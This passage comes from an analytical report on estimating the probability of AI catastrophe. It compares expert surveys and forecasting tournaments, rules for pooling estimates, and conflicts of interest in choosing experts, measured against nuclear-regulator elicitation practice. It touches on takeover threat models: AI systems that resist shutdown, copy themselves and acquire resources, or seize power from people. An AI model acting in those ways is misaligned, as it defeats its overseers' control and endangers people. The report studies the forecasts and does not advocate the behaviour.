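Only one of these figures is below the target of one in a million. The rows cover different events, so they don't measure a single risk, and the MIT figures in particular shouldn't be read as estimates of mass death. But the choice of event makes little difference to the comparison with the target. The lowest figure for the whole century is for extinction, the least likely outcome, and it is still 49 times the target.

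These answers are weak evidence about the true probability. Most respondents answered in percentages, and members of the public have given far lower answers when asked for odds. The answers are better evidence of what informed people believe. A developer who claims to have reached a one-in-a-million probability of catastrophe can't appeal to expert opinion, and would need evidence strong enough to persuade most experts that their estimates are hundreds of times too high.

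### The superforecasters' one in a million

The superforecasters' forecast for 2030 seems at first to provide the support such a developer would need. A probability of 0.0001% over about eight years is roughly one in 8 million per year, well below the target.

Their forecasts for later dates give a different impression. The differences between the medians can be used to estimate the approximate yearly probability of extinction in each period.

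| Period | Approximate yearly probability | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | 1 in 8 million | 0.12 |
| 2031 to 2050 | 1 in 67,000 | 15 |
| 2051 to 2100 | 1 in 14,000 | 70 |

The yearly risk rises more than a hundredfold after 2030, probably because superforecasters didn't expect sufficiently powerful AI to exist before then. Hadshar reports that one of the main arguments in the team discussions was over whether it would arrive in time. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters also answered a question that assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. Their median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1% with that assumption and 0.225% without it.

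A very low probability over a short period can therefore be a forecast about timing. An engineer might say that a dam has almost no chance of bursting this year because it is still being built. She may be right, but her figure doesn't help a regulator decide whether the reservoir can be filled safely.

Such a forecast is also only as reliable as the forecaster's view of how fast AI will progress. Suppose there was a 1% chance in 2022 that AI capable of causing extinction would arrive before 2030. For the total risk of extinction by the end of 2030 to stay at one in a million, the chance that this AI would cause extinction by then had to be below 1 in 10,000. If the chance of early arrival was 10%, the chance that the AI would then cause extinction had to be below 1 in 100,000. The superforecasters turned out to have underestimated several kinds of AI progress, so their confidence about timing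 deserves less trust than it did in 2022.

The definition of extinction also helps explain the low figure. To meet it, AI would have to kill nearly everyone, including people in remote places, within about eight years. Some teams argued that this would be extremely difficult and that an AI system would have little reason to do it. Superforecasters thought the death of 10% of humanity by 2030 was 100 times more likely than extinction, and that estimate is 12 times the yearly target. Loss of control needn't involve any deaths, so it could be much more likely than extinction by 2030.

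The forecasters also probably couldn't tell a one-in-a-million chance from one in 100,000. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2030 at 0.01%, but their medians for AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes add up to only 0.0015%. The tournament had no separate forecast for biological risks by 2030, but superforecasters put the chance of extinction from them at 0.012% for the rest of the century, so they are unlikely to account for the gap. The medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for all causes, and some forecasters may have had other causes in mind. Still, the size of the gap suggests that such small figures could easily be several times too high or too low.

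The forecasters had little reason to be more precise, since nobody would be left to pay or collect a prize if humanity went extinct. Some may have chosen 0.0001% to mean "practically zero".

A few subgroups also gave forecasts below the target. The 16 superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts (reciprocal scoring) had a median of 0.0001% for extinction by 2030 and 0.002% by 2050, which is about 0.7 in a million per year. The five AI specialists who were best at it had a median of 0.0003% by 2030. These forecasters deserve extra weight if skill at reciprocal scoring goes with accuracy about distant events, but nobody has shown that it does. Superforecasters scored better mainly because they were better at predicting one another, and many of them already knew each other's views. Both subgroups' forecasts for 2100 were above the target, at 11 times the target for the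 superforecasters and about 30 times for the specialists.

The 2026 panel's median expert gave AI a 0.08% chance of killing 10% of humanity by 2030, even if progress was slow. That is eight times the superforecasters' 2022 figure for the same event, although the 2026 forecast covered about half as much time. Part of the difference comes from comparing experts with superforecasters, since the specialists in 2022 gave 0.35%.

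The institute's summary of the 2026 results has no figure for extinction, but the tournament results can be used to make a rough estimate. If extinction is a hundredth as likely as the death of 10% of humanity, as the superforecasters thought in 2022, the 2026 medians imply a yearly extinction risk of about 2 in a million with slow progress and 22 in a million with rapid progress. The specialists' 2022 answers put the two probabilities closer together, and their ratio gives about 10 and 130 in a million. So if progress is slow, some forecasters might accept a figure not far from one in a million for extinction in the next few years. That figure has much less support for a longer period, rapid progress or a less extreme event.

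### Which of these were structured elicitations

None of the four studies would count as a full elicitation under the NRC's guidance, though some were more structured than others.

| Study | How participants interacted | How the organisers combined answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey | No interaction | Medians and means |
| 2026 panel | Participants gave written reasons with their forecasts | Medians |
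| MIT study | Three anonymous rounds, with others' answers and comments shown between them | Means |
| 2022 tournament | Four stages, with team discussion and written arguments | Medians |

The MIT study used Delphi, one of the lighter methods described earlier. Its organisers tested the questions on six experts who thought aloud, a small version of the NRC's pilot stage. But the study's participants never met to defend their estimates, and they worked from brief descriptions. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic mitigations" vague, and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. In an NRC study, the panel would settle what the term meant before anyone gave an estimate.

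The tournament came closest to the nuclear procedure. Participants argued at length, saw opposing views, revised their forecasts and recorded their reasons in writing. But unlike an NRC panel, they did not work from a common body of evidence assembled for each question. No team of integrators judged which arguments were defensible and justified a final distribution to independent reviewers. The organisers instead took the median of each group, which left two answers that differed by a factor of eight.

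All four studies also asked for overall estimates. The NRC has experts divide a problem into narrow questions, partly so that reviewers can see which assumption produces a surprising result. One respondent may answer 3% for extinction by 2100 because they think dangerous AI is unlikely to be built, while another gives the same answer because they think developers will probably build it but keep it under control. These two respondents would disagree about almost every safety measure.

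The existing studies give little sign that a more rigorous procedure produces lower estimates. The AI specialists in the tournament spent months on the subject and gave a median of 3% for extinction. That was not far below the 5% that AI researchers gave for extinction or disempowerment in a single questionnaire the following year. The superforecasters gave much lower figures, but they had followed the same procedure as the specialists.

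## Expert disagreement and the choice of how to combine estimates

When experts' answers differ by a factor of thousands, the rule for combining them can determine whether a panel's estimate meets the one-in-a-million target. Analysts mostly choose among the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the median. Each is reasonable in some circumstances, but they give very different weight to a single high estimate.

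### One panel, three answers

Suppose nine experts put the yearly probability of loss of control at one in a million and a tenth puts it at 1%. The arithmetic mean is

(9 × 0.000001 + 0.01) / 10 ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000.

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten answers multiplied together, which amounts to averaging their exponents. Nine experts answered 10^-6 and one answered 10^-2, so the average exponent is −5.6, and 10^-5.6 is about 2.5 in a million. The median, or middle answer, is 1 in a million. The panel's estimate is therefore at the target using the median, about 2.5 times the target using the geometric mean, and about a thousand times the target using the arithmetic mean.

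The next table shows what happens when a few answers change. All the results are in millionths, so the target is 1.

| Panel of ten | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine say 1 in a million, one says 1% | 1,000 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Nine say 1 in a million, one says 10% | 10,000 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Six say 1 in a million, four say 1% | 4,000 | 40 | 1 |
| Eight say 1 in a million, one says 1%, one says 1 in a trillion | 1,000 | 0.63 | 1 |

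With the arithmetic mean, any one expert can keep a panel's combined estimate from being very low. For twelve experts to average one in a million or less, their answers must add up to no more than 12 in a million. If one expert's answer is higher than that, the average will be above one in a million even if the other eleven all say zero. An expert who rounds a small risk up to 1% exceeds the limit by a factor of more than 800.

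### The case for each rule

Statisticians call the arithmetic mean of probabilities linear pooling. It suits an analyst who thinks any of the experts might be right and can't tell which. If there is a 10% chance that the tenth expert is right, and she says 1%, that alone adds 1 in 1,000 to the combined estimate. The nine lower estimates can't offset this, because they apply only if she is wrong. The drawback is that 99.9% of the result comes from one person, who may have misread the question.

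Geometric pooling is usually applied to odds, p/(1 − p), which are almost the same as probabilities when the probabilities are small. Its advantage is that pooling odds gives the same result whether analysts combine the experts' estimates before or after updating on shared evidence. Suppose nine experts put the chance that people lose control of AI this year at 1 in a million, and a tenth puts it at 1%. A test then produces a result that was certain to appear if people are going to lose control, and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing otherwise. By Bayes' rule, each expert multiplies her odds by 1,000, so the nine move to about 1 in 1,000 and the tenth moves to 91%. The geometric mean becomes 0.25% in either order. The arithmetic mean is 9% if the experts update first, but 50% if the analyst combines their original estimates and then updates the result.

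That inconsistency disappears if the analyst also revises the experts' weights. The tenth expert thought the test result was about 11 times as likely as her colleagues did, so the result is evidence in her favour. Giving her updated estimate 11 times the weight of each colleague's brings the arithmetic mean to 50%, the same as pooling first and then updating. The Bayesian argument is therefore a good objection to never revising equal weights, but a weaker one to linear pooling itself.

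The geometric mean also greatly reduces the effect of a minority warning. In the example, one expert who thinks the risk is 10,000 times higher raises the panel's figure only two and a half times. Extremely low estimates affect the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean. A single estimate of 1 in a trillion brings the panel's figure below the target, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero.

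The median limits the effect of typing errors and extreme answers in either direction because it ignores how far each answer lies from the middle. For the same reason, a panel of ten could have a median of one in a million even if four of its experts were certain of disaster. That median means that about half the panel gave that probability or a lower one, but it does not show how high the other estimates were.

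The choice of rule also matters in real surveys. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean of the same 1,321 answers as 16.2%, because most answers were low and a minority were very high. The self-selected audience at a Harvard event was far more worried. Its answers to an adapted version of the question had a mean of 50.5% and a median between 40% and 60%, so the choice of rule made little difference there.

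### Scatter and rival world views

Experts can disagree because they read the same evidence slightly differently, or because they have different accounts of how the world works. Five engineers who use the same model of a valve might estimate its failure probability at 0.3, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 in a million. The arithmetic mean is 1.4 in a million, the geometric mean 0.98 and the median 1. Any of these would be adequate as a combined estimate, and asking more engineers would probably improve it, because their errors would partly cancel.

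Now suppose that nine experts think of AI systems as tools that people can always switch off, and one thinks advanced systems will resist. Their answers reflect two different views of AI rather than noisy readings of one quantity. A larger panel would show how common each view is among the people invited, and the organiser could change the result by inviting more people who hold one of them. If the analyst gave each view half the weight, the arithmetic mean would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. The mean would reach the target only if the tenth expert's view had a weight below 1 in 10,000. Performance weighting could not justify a weight that small, because seed questions about ordinary quantities don't test either view.

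### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The best evidence that AI experts disagree in the second way comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to its 2022 tournament. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject.

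Participants debated online and had a video call every two weeks with a member of the other camp, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that keeps humanity tiny or very poor for at least a million years.

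| Group | Starting median | Final median | Starting mean | Final mean | Final range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them cited the response of governments and the public to AI after the release of GPT-4, which they would have seen anyway. Five sceptics raised theirs and four lowered them. (Another raised a forecast only to correct a typing error.)

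The sceptics' highest final forecast was 2% and the other group's lowest was 2.4%, so the median of all 22 forecasts, 2.2%, falls between the two groups. The arithmetic mean is about 12%. As yearly rates, these are roughly 300 and 1,700 times the target, and neither is close to the typical view in either group. The lowest forecast is equivalent to about 1 in 80 million per year, so at least one of the 22 forecasters would accept a claim of one in a million.

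The project tested several explanations for the gap. Misunderstanding did not explain it well, since each side could describe the other's arguments well. The two sides' main disagreement was not about the near future either. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

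Rosenberg and colleagues work through this crux for a sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.2% and a concerned participant who puts it at 22.9%. If testers find these abilities, the sceptic moves to 0.22% and the concerned participant to 30.5%, so they disagree more. If testers don't, the concerned participant drops to 19.4% and the gap narrows. On average, learning the answer would remove only about 5% of their disagreement. Other sceptics would react more strongly. One would go from 0.02% to 5% if testers found the abilities, but gave that only a 0.1% chance of happening.

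Their long-term expectations differed much more. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the median date by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, not far from the concerned group's 40%.

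One participant described the two styles of reasoning as "default-success" and "default-failure". Sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that must go right for it to survive. Suppose each list has six steps, and each step has a 50% chance given the ones before it. The chance that all six happen is 1.6%, so the probability of extinction is 1.6% using the sceptics' list and 98.4% using the other. Averaging the two gives 50%, which doesn't help anyone decide which list describes the world accurately.

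Rosenberg and colleagues also concluded that the concerned group trusted long theoretical arguments more. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that this is a difference in world view only if the group reasons that way about other subjects, and that otherwise it could be special pleading. Another suggested that anyone predicting a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who expects things to continue as before. The project can't settle which explanation is right, because it covered only AI. It also can't show how common each view is among experts, because it had only 22 participants and the organisers selected most of them for their opposing views.

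The 2023 project gives little reason to expect that longer debate would produce agreement. But it did identify what the participants disagreed about, which a pooled estimate would not have shown.

### Does unfamiliarity explain the scepticism?

Some of the disagreement could come from experts who don't know the relevant research. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their beliefs clustered into two views, one of AI as a controllable tool and the other of AI as an uncontrollable agent. Many respondents knew little about AI safety. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.

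People who knew the safety literature were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments rather than from rejecting them.

The survey gives this explanation only modest support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. When Field had respondents read a short passage about AI risk, their opinions barely changed. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration read far more than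 that, and their final estimate was still 0.12%. Only about one in ten people answered Field's survey invitation, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

A newer study, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), looked at arguments instead of knowledge. It used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. It compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk in 7,477 conflicting pairs and classified the basic points on which each pair disagreed.

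| Type of claim | Share of basic disagreements | Share of all claims made |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

In one pair, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current AI can do. LeCun expects abilities to arrive gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be permanent. The most common pessimistic argument in the collection was that people would lose control of a misaligned superintelligence, which would pursue goals that leave no place for them.

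Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and the models had to infer many unstated premises. But Koçak and colleagues reached much the same result as the adversarial collaboration by a very different method. If the main disputes are about causes, experiments could narrow some of them. Until they do, a pooled estimate depends heavily on how many panelists support each causal explanation.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

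The strongest argument for using geometric means on AI risk comes from *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder. The essay claims that people overestimate the risk because they ignore their uncertainty about each step towards catastrophe. Its six-step model is based on work by Joseph Carlsmith, and 42 readers of online forums estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

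| Step, once someone has invented human-level AI | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Strong incentives exist to build and use it | 97.2% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| It gains access to something that lets it do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
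| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying the averages gives 18.7%. But a low answer at any step lowers the product, and a high answer elsewhere can't fully offset it, because no probability can exceed 100%. For example, six steps at 60% multiply to about 5%. Lowering one of them to 10% cuts the product to 0.8%, while raising one to 100% increases it only to 8%.

To allow for this, the essay's author had a computer choose one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers and repeat the process 5,000 times. More than half the results were below 3%, and their geometric mean (calculated from odds) was 1.6%. The author concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, though a few of the simulated worlds were extremely dangerous.

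Choosing each step's answer separately treats the steps as independent, which is doubtful because someone who is optimistic about one step is often optimistic about the others. Suppose one respondent says 10% at each of six steps and another says 90%. Multiplying each respondent's answers gives one in a million and 53%, with an arithmetic mean of 27%. If a computer instead picks one of the two answers at random for each step, the average answer at each step is 50% and the expected product falls to 1.6%. Random picking creates many sets of answers that are high for some steps and low for others, which neither respondent gave.

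In the actual survey, mixing mattered less than the choice of mean.

| How the answers were multiplied | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed across respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |

For a decision, the arithmetic mean is usually the right choice because it gives the expected probability. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two dams stands above a town. One has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of bursting this year, and the other 1 in 100. The town's chance of a flood is the arithmetic mean, about 1 in 200. The geometric mean is 1 in 10,000, and an insurer who used it to set premiums would collect about a fiftieth of the expected claims. The residents need protection from the more dangerous dam even though there is a 50% chance that they live below the safer one.

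A geometric mean can still be a sensible way to combine the experts' estimates of each input, if their answers scatter around a shared model. The analyst can then work out the distribution of the final risk and take its arithmetic mean. This wouldn't support a claim of one in a million per year here, because even a 1.6% risk spread over a century is about 160 times that rate.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* is more persuasive when it argues that a single number leaves out information a decision-maker could use. The expected risk of 1 in 200 is enough to price the town's insurance for this year, but an engineer would first want to know which dam the town has. A regulator who saw only the 1 in 1,000 from the ten-expert panel wouldn't know whether everyone had said 1 in 1,000 or one person had said 1%. If one person had said 1%, the regulator should ask for that person's reasons and look for evidence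 that could test them. In the essay's simulations, the step that best separated low-risk from high-risk worlds, apart from deliberate misuse, was whether people could contain an AI system that had begun to seize power. The self-described experts in the survey put the chance that containment would fail at 76%, compared with 57% for all respondents.

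## Who the experts are: selection, conflicts of interest and independence

The choice of experts can affect the result as much as the method for combining their answers. An organiser could follow every other rule of elicitation and still get a low or high figure by choosing a panel likely to give one. Nuclear regulators have rules to prevent this, but these are hard to apply to AI because many of the people who know the systems best either work for the companies that build them or have made careers of warning about them.

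### The NRC's rules for choosing a panel

An NRC panel should represent the wider technical community and include leaders who know where experts in the field agree and disagree. Members speak for themselves rather than for their employers, and must disclose potential conflicts of interest at the start, including ties that only appear to be conflicts.

The rule about money is stricter. Organisers should not elicit judgements from anyone who works for, or receives substantial support from, a licensee (a company with a licence to run a nuclear facility) or an applicant for a licence. People whose knowledge is unique in the field are exempt. The NRC also repeats older advice on waste repositories, which lists close working relationships with the safety assessors and opinions that no data or argument could change as possible conflicts.

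People in the nuclear industry have much of the practical knowledge about reactors, and a complete ban on their participation would exclude it. The NRC's acknowledgements for its three pilot projects name people from a plant operator (Constellation Energy), the power industry's research institute and two consultancies, alongside staff of national laboratories and the NRC. Industry experts can serve as resource experts, who make no estimates. If they do give estimates, having to defend those estimates in front of colleagues helps counter a bias that other panellists can recognise, but not one that the whole panel shares.

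Expertise can also be too narrow. The valve project needed people who understood risk models, valves and pipes, and few candidates knew all three. Its six experts mostly answered every question, including those outside their specialisms, and then rated their own expertise on a scale of 1 to 5. The project team didn't think this worked very well and listed it as a possible source of bias. Questions about loss of control of AI cover far more subjects than the valve project did.

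### Applying the rules to AI

If "developer" replaced "licensee", the NRC's rule would exclude the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from giving estimates, and probably also outside researchers who depend on those companies for funding. But the exception for unique knowledge could allow many of them to take part. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) notes that company staff have seen models that the public has not. That advantage may grow. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers what companies would do with models able to speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20% expected a public release.

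The nuclear rule also suits a field where the main conflict of interest pushes risk estimates in one direction, because a licensee's staff benefit if the panel finds the plant safe. In AI, financial and career interests can push an estimate down or up.

### Ties that could lower an estimate

Many employees of AI companies own part of the business. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion when it raised money in February 2026, and by September Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that a planned stock market listing could value it at $2 trillion. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites an estimate that each of the seven co-founders holds about 1.8%, which would be worth $36 billion at the higher valuation. All seven have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. The pledge reduces what they would personally lose if a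 regulator found the company's products too dangerous, but the causes they care about would bear the rest of the loss.

Employers can also restrict what people say. According to a Vox report quoted by Futurism, OpenAI's agreement for departing staff forbade them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars. Telling a panel that OpenAI's models were dangerous might have breached the agreement. Days after Vox's report in May 2024, OpenAI released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms and said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

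There is little evidence that these ties change people's estimates. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a University College London survey in which researchers in companies were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI's risks. But *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by team member Karanam, reports that when the survey asked what worried researchers most, about 3% in both industry and academia named existential risk. Nobody appears to have compared the estimates of similar employees with and without equity.

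### Ties that could raise an estimate

Safety researchers often depend on funders who think AI is dangerous. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has acknowledged that it provides too large a share of charitable funding for AI safety and has called for more funders. (Transformer, which reports this, gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving.) A researcher who concluded that the risk was one in a million would weaken the case for their next grant.

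People also tend to enter AI safety because they are already worried, so a panel of safety researchers would probably give high estimates even if money influenced none of them. Some may have become worried by studying the evidence, so their estimates aren't necessarily biased, but the panel would not represent AI researchers in general.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, agreed, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. The exchange came weeks before the company's planned stock market listing. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or calculated fear marketing. Critics say that AI companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations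 and to attract regulation that would protect them from competitors. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*, however, describes the warning as a potential complication for the listing. If observers can't agree whether a warning helps or hurts the company, a regulator can't correct for an employee's equity by just adjusting the estimate upwards.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said more senior employees were generally more concerned. If so, the people with the most equity may not give the lowest estimates. But Marks offered no data, and a company founded partly out of concern about safety may promote people who share that concern. Publicity may also be an incentive. Coxon's post had more than 110 million views, which a cautious statement would have been unlikely to attract.

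Several insiders have followed the NRC's rule about speaking for oneself, at least in form. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that month, said there was a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduced a later interview by saying that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen. A disclaimer like this clarifies whose opinion it is but doesn't change the speaker's ties.

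A developer that commissions a panel to support a claimed catastrophe probability of one in a million would benefit from a low estimate, so a regulator has most reason to worry about ties that push estimates down. But removing every developer's employee while keeping every safety researcher, or the reverse, would still leave the panel lopsided.

### How much the sample changes the answer

Field and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of a divide between researchers at leading AI companies and academics. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. The remaining five came from other businesses and nonprofits.

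The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to AI that can automate AI research. Academics were more divided, with several expecting major obstacles, and were more sceptical that automation would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. The two groups work under different pressures. Company researchers said that their leaders encouraged discussion of these scenarios, while one academic said that raising them risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another described criticism as part of academic culture. Company researchers said they had watched earlier sceptical predictions fail. Some participants pointed out that firm believers tend to leave universities for AI companies, and sceptics said that companies have a reason to exaggerate progress to investors.

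The study has several weaknesses as evidence about a wider population. Ten participants came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. One researcher developed the themes alone, and an AI model sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The interviews didn't produce estimates of the probability of loss of control, but participants disagreed about one of the main routes to it, and that disagreement would probably affect such estimates.

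The mix of academics and company researchers could easily decide a panel's result. Suppose academics all put the yearly risk at one in a million and company researchers all put it at one in a thousand. A panel of seven academics and five company researchers would have a median of one in a million. If the organiser replaced two of the academics with company researchers, the median would rise to one in a thousand.

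The University College London survey had a much larger sample. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses they analysed came from about 4.3% of those invited. Asked for the one thing that most worried them about AI, 10.6% named malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation, 4% alignment and control, and 3.4% existential risk.

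O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention extinction receives. It is good evidence about researchers' priorities but weak evidence about probabilities. Someone could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The survey also predates two years of rapid progress, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, about half the sample, were more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5%, against 1% of those who disagreed). A sample with more believers in rapid progress would probably have given a different answer.

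### Criticism of the 2023 survey

The 2023 survey of AI researchers has drawn more criticism than any other, partly because its median estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction or disempowerment was widely reported. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism, a charitable movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections from some of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take part.

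Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main US association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many reflected the viewpoint of people worried about extinction, and that some required respondents to assume that AI would eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven answered the survey but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell ignored the invitation, as she does most emails from strangers, and suspected that the people who did answer would be more junior or keener to be heard. She also objected that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for predictions treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future.

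Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should measure whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously. She pointed out that she had written a detailed case against expecting AI to cause extinction, and said her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people assumed. Her team had also invited more people and added conferences to make the sample more representative.

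These replies deal better with the charge of bad faith than with the problem of who answered. The organisers had taken steps to limit self-selection, but Dietterich's case shows that a sceptic could still drop out after seeing the questions. His objection that the questions assume advanced AI applies to only some of them. Van Erven's objection is more serious for anyone using the answers as estimates, because two respondents could have had entirely different events in mind.

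Non-response alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the survey's answers and the one-in-a-million target. If the 15% who answered all put the risk above the target, at least 59% of the rest would have to put it below the target for the whole group's median to fall below it. Those who didn't answer may well have been less worried, but they would have to be extremely different from those who did. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had carried out a careful risk analysis, a criticism that applies whatever the response rate. The survey did not ask them to justify their answers.

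### Twelve experts who count as two

A panel can be free of conflicts and still contain much less information than its size suggests, because its members may make the same mistakes. Suppose that all the experts' errors have the same variance, σ², and that any two experts' errors have a correlation of r. If r is 0 their errors are unrelated, and if r is 1 they all make the same error. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of

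σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m fully independent experts has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective panel size:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Twelve experts with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent experts, because 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.5) = 12 / 6.5, or about 1.8.

| Number of experts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
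|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 272 | 272 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 2,778 | 2,778 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The last two rows use the sizes of the MIT study and the 2023 survey. The effective size cannot exceed 1/r, so with a correlation r of 0.5, even thousands of respondents count as at most two independent ones.

For very small probabilities, the formula is better applied to the exponents. Suppose each expert is typically wrong by a factor of 10. The geometric mean of twelve independent estimates would typically be wrong by a factor of about 2. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, that factor would be about 5, and adding a thousand more experts would barely reduce it.

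Experts who share errors can agree closely, and an observer might take their agreement as a sign of accuracy. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, experts who are typically wrong by a factor of 10 would differ from their panel's average by a factor of only about 2. Nobody can measure this correlation for estimates of loss of control, because that would require knowing the true probability. Seed questions could reveal shared errors only on ordinary quantities.

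The correlation is likely to be substantial because experts read the same papers and test the same few models. Several participants interviewed by Field and colleagues judged progress by the same measure, METR's estimate of how long a task AI can complete on its own. If that measure is misleading, their judgments will all be wrong in the same direction. Participants also said that colleagues with similar affiliations tended to think alike. A panel of language models trained on much the same text would have a similar weakness.

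Some of the people involved also have close personal ties. Fortune (2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company to work on safety planning, including its responsible scaling policy. The 2026 version of that policy recommends outside review by bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic. According to Transformer, Karnofsky has acknowledged that many employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviews. These ties make it harder to treat a developer, its reviewers and their funders as independent sources, though they don't show that anyone's judgement is wrong.

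### Forecasters from outside the field

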